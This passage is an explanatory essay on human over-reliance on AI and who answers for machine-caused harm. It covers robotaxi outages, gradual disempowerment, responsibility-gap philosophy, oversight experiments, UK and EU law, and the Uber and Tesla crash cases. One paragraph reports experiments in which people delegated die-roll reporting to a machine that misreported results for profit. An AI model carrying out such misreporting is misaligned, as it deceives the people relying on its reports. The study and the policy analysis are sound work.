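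Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars first. A remote worker who sees one car's request at a time would struggle to find the right order.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests for help and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. These changes should help in the next power cut but would do less in an earthquake that damaged both roads and mobile networks. The city asked regulators to plan for such emergencies. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules.

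A single fault inside the system can also stop many vehicles at once. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web (2026) contrasted this with a human driver falling ill at the wheel, which creates a single hazard. It also quoted Jack Stilgoe, a technology policy researcher at University College London, who thinks the technology may be safer on average but can "still go wrong in completely new ways".

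### Whether a society could still correct its systems

If a robotaxi company suspends its service, people can take buses instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a society that had handed most of its work to AI might have no such alternative. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI did most of this work, both could ignore people with fewer consequences, and strikes or boycotts would be much less effective.

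This can happen even if every AI system obeys the people using it. A company that keeps human workers after its rivals have replaced theirs may go bankrupt, so each company has a reason to switch even if its managers dislike the overall result. The loss may also spread, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. People who later wanted to reverse the change would have less power to do so.

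The strongest objection is that people would keep control even if AI replaced most human work. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes and courts protect their savings. Citizens could also use AI to expose corruption or understand a proposed law, which might make institutions easier to correct. Defenders of the argument can reply that working people still staff the courts and police that protect pensioners, and that an AI that serves its owner may work against everyone else.

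Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. This suggests that the outcome depends on what a society has in place before its government stops needing people's work, which is a reason to protect elections and courts early. Norway's example doesn't show that existing institutions would survive a much larger change. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is still a forecast, although its first steps can be observed, such as companies replacing staff because their rivals do.

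How highly experts rank over-reliance among AI risks depends on what they are asked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts chose the three that concerned them most, but 20th by expected severity over the next five years.

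The two rankings came from different sets of people, because everyone chose their top concerns but experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may also have missed some of what worried people. The scale counts harms such as deaths and financial losses, whereas dependence often does harm by making another failure worse. If a cyberattack disabled hospital software and doctors couldn't cope without it, an expert might reasonably count the deaths under cyberattacks. Five years is also a short time for a profession to lose its skills. Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with practical safeguards, so they did not consider even the low-ranked risks negligible. These estimates are judgments, not measured frequencies.

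### What to practise, test and let go

People who may have to take over need regular practice without the machine, as Bainbridge argued. In 2013, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. For doctors, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of their performance with and without it.

Auditing individual doctors would be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before it introduced AI and 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI was introduced, so one doctor would need nearly five years to do 820. Hospitals could pool their doctors' results, or test each doctor on recorded procedures with growths in known positions. Using recordings would also avoid withholding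 AI from patients who might benefit, as the Norwegian beginners' patients did but those of their experienced colleagues apparently did not.

Organisations also have to test their fallbacks under the load of a real failure. SFMTA wants robotaxi companies to write emergency plans, test them with city agencies in discussion exercises and on the road, and update them as their fleets grow. A useful exercise would have several hundred cars request help at once while dispatchers ring the hotline. It should also establish who moves the stalled cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes a later public hearing at which the city and Waymo agreed that companies relied too much on first responders to move them.

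Using several suppliers limits how much can fail together, provided they don't depend on the same network, power supply or underlying AI model. It costs more because staff must learn several systems. A small supplier's product may also fail more often. Sending each update to a small part of the fleet first is cheaper and gives some of the same protection. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, staff would have had about 85,000 to repair. Staged updates don't help in a power cut, which affects every car in the area at once.

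No organisation can preserve every skill that its machines replace, and most people manage well without being able to do long division quickly. A skill can reasonably lapse if a failure leaves enough time for another fallback to take over and nobody needs the skill to judge the machine's work. Passengers in self-driving cars can forget how to drive as long as the car can stop somewhere safe and someone else can move it. Junior engineers still need to learn to debug, because they will have to find the errors in code that AI writes. The hypothetical hospital might let its doctors forget how to calculate the volume of a bleed by hand, but not how to recognise one, and it should record who made that decision and when they will review it.

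## Whether anyone is answerable when the machine decides

Recording who made a decision is useful only if it is fair to ask that person to answer for it. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome, whether or not anyone deserves blame or owes compensation. A patient whose doctor misses a bleed knows whom to ask for an explanation. If software misses it, the doctor may not know why, the engineers may never have heard of the patient, and each may honestly say the mistake was not theirs. Some philosophers think such cases can leave nobody responsible, while others think somebody almost always is.

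### How a responsibility gap could arise

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the results if it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it has a flaw. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule seems fair because it assigns responsibility to whoever had control. People know what a candle normally does, so its owner can decide how to use it safely.

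Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be answerable for what it does. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm. Society blames nobody and shares the cost. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, learns from the ground it has crossed, and falls into a hole after misjudging new terrain. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle collected the misleading data after it landed.

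Matthias imagines a robot pet in a home that adjusts the way it walks and learns to gallop because this saves battery power. It then runs into a small child and injures him. The parents switched the robot on but did not know it would gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it to.

The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and knew enough about what might happen.
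2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves its maker, so the maker cannot predict it.
3. The user cannot predict it either, and often cannot watch it closely enough to step in.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. When a learning machine causes harm, there may therefore be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied this reasoning to weapons by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that this could happen, or if the aircraft had learned to make choices they could not foresee. It is more reasonable to blame the commander who launched it, but this becomes less fair the more freely the aircraft chooses its targets. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people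 found morally compelling.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders don't control their choices, but who are too young to be blamed for them. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because they owe it to their enemies to have someone responsible for each death. He doesn't extend this conclusion to simpler weapons, and accepts that an officer who fires a long-range shell is responsible if it lands in the wrong place, because she took that risk when she fired. He later held that engineers are responsible for all crashes of their driverless cars. This is consistent with his argument about weapons only if a driverless car is more like the shell than the child soldier.

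The premise about prediction is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. If the hypothetical hospital's software stays the same between updates, the hospital can test that version on thousands of old scans before using it on a patient, but it still can't predict what the software will do with one particular scan. Matthias thinks statistics don't help here, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that any one of them will run without error. But a manager who installs software that gets one case in a hundred wrong knows that it will probably hurt somebody, even though she can't know whom. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that knowledge is enough to blame her.

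### Four gaps in one hospital

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. All four can appear in the case of the man the hospital sends home with a brain bleed, if the hospital is public and bought its software from a private company.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
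| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The engineers tested the software properly, the doctor followed her instructions, and neither could have foreseen this error |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own part | The doctor can't tell the man why the software cleared him or what her own judgment added |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain the decision to the public | A council committee asks for the reasons, and the company says they are a trade secret |
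| Active responsibility | Someone who treats preventing the harm as their job | The engineers worked on average accuracy and the managers on waiting times, so nobody looked for the patients most at risk |

A hospital can close one of these gaps without closing the others. An investigation might find that a manager ignored a worrying test report, which would identify someone to blame but not tell the man why the software misread his scan. A full technical explanation might satisfy him and also show that nobody was at fault.

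All four gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors that could not or would not explain the errors their systems made in allocating welfare benefits for American states. Large organisations had already created the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to find one who is responsible. AI adds more people, including those who supply and process its data.

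The causes vary, which is also a reason to doubt that any single remedy would be enough. Software that displayed its reasoning might help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would not oblige the company to open its files to the council. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that new technology or new law can close all the gaps without changes in how people work together.

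The gap in active responsibility matters most for safety because it is the only one that arises before anyone is hurt. It has two forms. A manager may sincerely believe that harm to users is not her concern, or she may know that it is but lack the training or courage to resist pressure from her superiors. Teaching her about her duties would help only in the first case.

### When nobody was careless

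Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that there may be gaps in culpability but thinks people worry about them too much. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can't predict or control, without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame. The vehicle's unpredictability doesn't excuse her, since it was a reason to take more care. Someone who ignores a known danger or wants to cause harm is also to blame. If gaps exist at all, they arise only when everyone took proper care.

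If Königs is right, careless people still deserve blame, so they still have reason to be careful. This answers a common fear, shared by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that people who can escape blame will have less reason to prevent harm.

He also rejects Sparrow's claim that armies disrespect their enemies by killing them when nobody is responsible. A government could show respect in other ways, such as building a monument to the dead. It would show much more respect by using whichever weapon killed the fewest civilians.

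The hospital example illustrates what Königs's view implies. The hospital's doctors wrongly sent home 20 people with bleeds a year, and the software sends home 12. Suppose carelessness explains eight of the doctors' errors but only two of the software's. Then the number of errors for which nobody is to blame has fallen from 12 to 10 a year, although their share of all errors has risen from 60% to 83%. A patient is now less likely to suffer a harm for which nobody is to blame, even though the gap looks larger to anyone who studies only the errors.

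Königs's argument depends on knowing what proper care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already raised this problem against Simpson and Müller, who compared AI to a bridge that collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution. Engineers largely agree on what those precautions are for a bridge, but not yet for AI. Until the profession decides whether it was careless to install scan-reading software without testing it separately on walk-in patients, an investigator could reasonably blame the hospital or excuse it.

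Fair blame also deters people only if someone can find out who was careless. If the company keeps the test records and the hospital never asked for them, an engineer may know that she deserves blame and that nobody will find out. Königs deliberately leaves out the problem of many hands, in which a dozen people might each take nearly enough care but their small omissions add up to harm.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. But Königs had considered this definition, and he says that if "gap" means an absence of responsibility that is already a problem, then his claim is that there are no gaps. Champagne may therefore be right about what the word means without giving a new reason to worry.

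Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that people can adapt to new kinds of machine. This is plausible over the long run, since people also had to work out how to hold large companies responsible. But adaptation takes time, and it does little for a patient harmed before it happens. His account also leaves open which of several possible practices a hospital should adopt.

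These disagreements partly predate AI. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace them to a long dispute about the role of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, in responsibility. Someone who thinks being responsible means deserving resentment will find more gaps than someone who thinks it means owing an explanation.

### What people still owe after they delegate

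Many people feel that some human must be responsible for what a machine does. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, defends this intuition by looking at the decision to delegate instead of the moment of harm. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adjust their pressure and speed to each person. A resident expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, although the developers had worked with physical therapists to make the robot safe.

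Porter argues that the harm still traces back to the people who chose to use the robot. Some of them delegated the task on the spot, such as the care home's manager, while others designed the robot, set its limits or approved it for this purpose. They decided that the robot would lift Tom, even though they did not control it when it hurt him.

Whether the managers deserve blame is a separate question. Porter thinks they do if they were negligent, and she also sets a stricter test. They should have considered moral values as well as the probability and severity of harm, and the robot's purpose should justify the risk it imposes. Sparing staff exhausting work while helping residents to stand might justify a small risk to Tom, but replacing a night nurse to save money might not, even if the robot and the risk were the same. Accuracy figures alone therefore can't show that the managers met their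 duty to the residents.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and suggests that being in command can itself make a person responsible. A commander can usually decide whether to launch a weapon near a village, even though she can't choose what it does in its last second.

These arguments identify people with a real connection to the harm, but they are less convincing as grounds for blame. The care home's manager could not have known about the lawnmower. If tracing the injury to him meant that he deserved punishment, he would be in much the same position as Sparrow's commander. It is much fairer if he owes Tom only an honest account of why he brought in the robot and what he will change.

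Baum and colleagues place a no-fault duty, which they call "strict moral answerability", on people who set AI agents to work. They base this duty on the person's earlier opportunity to take precautions. Because it demands less of a person than blame does, it can reasonably apply to people with less control and knowledge. It's easier to justify asking the manager for an explanation than asking him to accept guilt.

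The manager can explain why he bought the robot, but he doesn't have the facts to explain why it pulled so hard. Only the developer may be able to find them. If the developer has gone out of business or refuses to share its records, the manager will owe Tom an explanation he can't give. He could have reduced this risk by insisting on access to the records before he signed the contract.

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by saying they do. The head of the hospital department might tell patients she will answer for everything the software decides. Her promise could give them a right to an explanation from her, but it could not make her deserve blame for an error she could not have prevented. An institution could also abuse such promises by getting a junior doctor to make one, which would turn the doctor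 into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

Responsibility for a choice between terrible outcomes can be a heavy burden, even for someone who chooses well. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility for this reason. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, a doctor will fail one of them whatever she does. If a machine chooses, she doesn't have to live with having decided who went without the bed.

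The doctor's relief is real, and it may help her keep working. But the machine needs a rule, such as giving the bed to the patient with the better chance of survival. Somebody has to choose that rule and decide whether age or disability should count. The hard choice is now made by a committee, whose members have more time than the doctor and don't know the patients. That may be better, provided the family of the patient who died can find the committee and ask for its reasons. Danaher's argument supports sparing one person the guilt much better than it supports leaving the family with nobody to ask.

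Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant locate the problem in the relationship between machines and the people they affect. Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap* describes this problem as a critical imbalance in people's interactions with AI. A doctor who misses a bleed may have to face the patient's family, and she can feel ashamed, lose their trust or lose her job. Doctor and patient are each exposed to the other's judgment, but software has nothing to lose if the patient thinks badly of it.

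This helps explain why a good error rate may not satisfy someone who has been hurt, and why a printed list of the software's reasons is a poor substitute for a conversation, even if every reason is correct. The imbalance doesn't have to extend to the whole institution, since the company's directors can meet the patient and regulators can take away the company's permission to sell. A hospital could restore much of what is missing by having a person with something at stake hear the complaint, but that person would need the power to change the software.

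Another way to reduce the imbalance is to make the machine itself subject to sanctions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating some AI agents as persons for limited purposes. An example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The proposal is modelled on maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owners are out of reach. A court could likewise seize the agent's money or shut down its software.

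The proposal by Leibo and colleagues avoids Sparrow's objection to punishing machines because it doesn't require the sanction to make the agent suffer. A sanction could still compensate a victim, or protect other people by stopping a dangerous agent. But it wouldn't produce anyone who could explain or regret what happened. People might also set up such agents to avoid being held responsible themselves, so the arrangement suits agents that really have no owner better than it suits a hospital's software.

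### What people feel and judge

Who is responsible is a philosophical question, but psychologists can measure who feels responsible and whom people blame. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which 274 people recruited online oversaw a delivery drone on video. Each watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and then had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always displayed six actions, but an AI system could block some as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

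Participants with one option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The one-option group also made the fastest and most accurate decisions. Their accuracy is unsurprising, because in the first nine flights their only option was always the right one. Participants with two options did not do significantly better than those with six.

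Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of cases. The researchers suggest that this option was not a meaningful choice because it could not save the drone. They conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains.

The groups with more freedom may have felt more responsible because they remembered their own errors, not because they had more freedom. People with only one option had little chance to crash the drone through their own mistakes in the first nine flights, while the other groups made more wrong decisions. The groups with similar accuracy also reported similar responsibility, which fits either explanation. Showing every group the same number of avoidable crashes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

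The last flight shows the difference between felt and fair responsibility. The researchers made every action lead to a crash, even those that looked sensible, so someone with six options had no more chance of saving the drone than someone with one. If she felt guilty because she had picked the action herself, her guilt was sincere but mistaken.

Participants also held the AI about as responsible as its developer. Most philosophers think a system like this can't be morally responsible. The ratings are useful to designers as evidence of what users believe, but they don't show that the users are right. An overseer who thinks the AI has moral judgment may check its advice less carefully.

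Feeling responsible doesn't always lead to action. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle. Their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. The more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over. These were reported intentions, so people might behave differently on a road.

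When people judge somebody else's accident, they may blame the human more than the machine. In 2020, Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for invented crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car and killed a pedestrian. If only the human or only the machine had made an error, people put more blame on the one that had. If both had, they blamed the driver more than the car. Elish found the same pattern in reports of real accidents, although judging a short description is much easier than judging evidence from a crash.

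Delegation can also change how people behave before any harm occurs. In experiments published by Köbis and colleagues in 2025, people could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. They were more dishonest when they delegated the report to a machine, especially if they could give it a general goal instead of an explicit rule. One explanation is that someone who asks a machine to maximise profit doesn't have to tell it to lie. A company might likewise ask for software that shortens waiting times without ordering it to send sick people home. Requiring managers to write down what the software may and may not do would make this evasion harder, though findings about cheating for small sums in an experiment may not apply to running a hospital.

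None of these studies can establish who deserves blame. Even if 90% of people in a survey blamed the driver, she might have had no time to react. People may also blame someone for reasons that have little to do with control. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes that the public may hold a wrongdoer responsible to reaffirm a community's moral values. To decide whether the blame is fair, an investigator has to find out what the driver knew, what she could have done and who put her in that position.

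Institutions can still use the experiments to anticipate mistakes. If people tend to blame the driver when the car also failed, an investigator should examine the car's records before interviewing the driver. If overseers stop feeling responsible when they have only one button to press, an employer shouldn't rely on conscience to keep them alert. It would be better to give them a real choice, or to admit that the machine is deciding and name someone else to answer for its decisions.

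## Where law and insurance place the duty

A legislature can avoid some disputes after an accident by deciding in advance who is responsible for a machine. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether the duty falls on a person or company able to prevent the harm, because punishing someone who could not have acted differently does little to stop the next accident. Britain's new law moves the duty from the driver to a company, the EU's AI Act requires organisations to provide competent overseers, and product liability makes manufacturers pay for defects.

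### A British driver who hands over the wheel

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", general responsibility for ensuring that an automated vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and the government can suspend the vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle breaks traffic law.

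The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she isn't criminally liable for how the car drives while its self-driving feature is on, so prosecutors can't charge her if it runs a red light. She still counts as the driver for other purposes. PACTS (2024), a British transport-safety charity, lists her remaining duties as keeping the car roadworthy, maintaining it and taking control when the car signals that she must. If she turns on the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, she faces up to two years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result.

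The car issues a "transition demand" for her to take over, which gives her a set period to respond. The government must make rules to ensure that she can perceive the demand, that the period is long enough and that the car drives safely until the period ends. The car must also deal safely with a failure to respond. Her immunity ends with the period, but if the car then breaks the rule on dealing safely with a failure to respond, prosecutors can't use that against her.

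The user also keeps her immunity if she takes control and something the car did earlier then results in an offence, provided she drove carefully and competently. A company therefore can't shift criminal blame to her by designing a car that hands back control a moment before a crash. This protects her much better than the certification standard for autopilots protects a pilot.

The British design places each duty on someone who can perform it, since a driver can check her tyres and the company can correct its software. But the details of the handover are still unsettled, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, leaves them to other rules. If the handover period is too short for a driver whose attention has lapsed, she will still have a duty she can't perform.

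The consultation proposes that automated cars match a careful and competent human driver, not just an average one. The department would judge this by how a car behaves, such as whether it anticipates hazards. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought even this standard was too low for machines, while others feared that a higher one would delay the benefits of automated cars.

The immunity doesn't cover drivers who supervise a system such as Tesla's Autopilot. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. Supervising drivers therefore remain liable for how the car drives, although studies of partial automation suggest that their attention may wander. Britain will at least restrict how companies describe these systems to them. From 7 January 2027, companies marketing to British users may use words such as "self-driving"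 and "driverless" only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

A robotaxi passenger has no driving duties. A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, so in a stoppage like the one in San Francisco, that duty would fall on a company that could add staff or recall its cars. Under a separate British law passed in 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

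Much of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to its *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The permit scheme for automated passenger services began on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

### Competent overseers under the EU's AI Act

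The EU's AI Act places duties on both the maker and the deployer of a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it appears to present a risk, suspend its use and inform the maker.

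If the hypothetical hospital's scan-reading software falls under these rules, the hospital has to equip its night doctor to oversee it. The articles don't make her personally liable if she fails to do so. Their list of what she needs resembles the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, so the duty falls on organisations that can provide the time, training and controls.

But neither article requires the hospital to measure how many errors she catches, as Green's proposal would. A hospital could give her a course, a stop button and written authority, and still not know whether she finds any missed bleeds.

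These duties do not yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the delayed part of the Act, which includes Articles 14 and 26. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the European External Action Service's announcement *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendments also let the European Commission limit how far the AI Act applies where medical device law already has similar requirements. Until the delayed rules apply, a hospital's duties come mainly from medical and employment law and from the ordinary duty of care.

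### Making the manufacturer pay for defects

The EU's revised product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control.

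Most patients may be unable to prove that an AI system is defective. Htin points out that under the directive, a court must presume the link between the AI and the harm when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The victim still has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption with its own evidence, such as system logs.

If defective software injures a patient and the hospital's doctor also made a mistake, such as failing to oversee the software attentively, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. The patient's own carelessness, however, can reduce the payment.

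California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. A defendant who took proper care may therefore still owe nothing, so the law leaves some responsibility gaps.

Htin argues that developers should bear more of the duty, drawing on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose 200 hospitals use software that misses a certain kind of bleed. The developer could correct it for $1 million, while extra checks would cost each hospital $100,000, or $20 million in total, so liability should clearly fall on the developer. But if one hospital's patients are harmed because it halved its night staff,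 that hospital could have prevented the harm much more cheaply than the developer.

Htin would still keep negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, as the main basis for liability. He worries that liability without fault would discourage innovation and open-source development. His version would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Deployers would have to train their staff to handle AI failures as well as normal use. The quality of the standard would matter a great deal, because a company could learn to produce the right documents without making its software safer.

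| | What the user must do | What the deployer must do | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Keep the car roadworthy and take control when asked | Detect and respond to problems, if it runs a driverless service | Keep the car driving safely and legally, if it is the authorised entity |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Nothing in her own name | Provide competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if it appears to present a risk | Build a system that people can understand, overrule and stop |
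| Product liability | Take care of her own safety, or risk lower compensation | Take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law | Compensate people whom a defect injures |

### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Htin says Vasquez was streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone.

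The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent braking for false alarms, then held back its response. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car.

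The investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. They also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of test drivers, which they traced to an inadequate safety culture. The company had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The investigators listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors too.

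In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The company had settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez could have prevented this death, so she only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone. Uber could also have prevented it by putting a second person back in the car, reviewing the recordings or correcting the software. These changes would have protected people from its other test cars too, but the criminal case put no pressure on Uber to make them. The British immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because her job was to monitor the car.

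### The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a later case, a jury did hold the manufacturer partly responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle and the couple beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

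McGee admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him, and settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued that its technology had nothing to do with the crash, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Fortune (2025) reports that the victims' lawyers offered to settle for $60 million and that Tesla refused.

In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The Washington Post's *Tesla ordered to pay $243 million in damages* (2025) reports that jurors found Autopilot partly to blame because it let McGee look away and did not warn him that the road was ending. Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* reports that they also found Tesla had let drivers use the system on roads other than highways.

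Reuters (2025) reported that the jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed 33%, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict didn't require him to pay his share, about $86 million. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the full $129 million if its product was defective, even though the driver was also at fault.

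Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) treats the verdict as a warning to Tesla that juries may not accept a strategy of blaming the driver. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, McGee, but also recognised that Tesla could have prevented the crash. Federal investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. McGee could make only one car safer, whereas Tesla could restrict Autopilot across its whole fleet. Percentages of fault apply to a single crash and don't reflect that difference, though punitive damages may.

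Tesla may not have to pay the full amount. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but an appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a July brief in which business groups oppose a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensation, but would not reduce them if the court based it on the full $129 million.

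### Contracts that pass on the loss

Companies can agree among themselves who will pay when an AI system causes harm, which insurers call risk transfer. Under OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, users had to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms also limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous year, which was $240 for someone paying $20 a month.

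A term like this is a reasonable warning to a lawyer to check a citation, because she can look it up. It is much less reasonable when the user can't judge the answer, or when careful checking would remove the speed that is the service's main benefit. The term also binds only the people who agree to it, so it doesn't bind a pedestrian who hasn't. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Utah's agreement with Nolla, unlike OpenAI's terms, keeps liability with the company.

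A deployer that accepts liability under a contract can now be less sure that its insurer will pay. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses for general business policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A deployer with such an exclusion has more reason to be careful, because it bears the loss itself, but a victim may get nothing if the deployer goes bankrupt.

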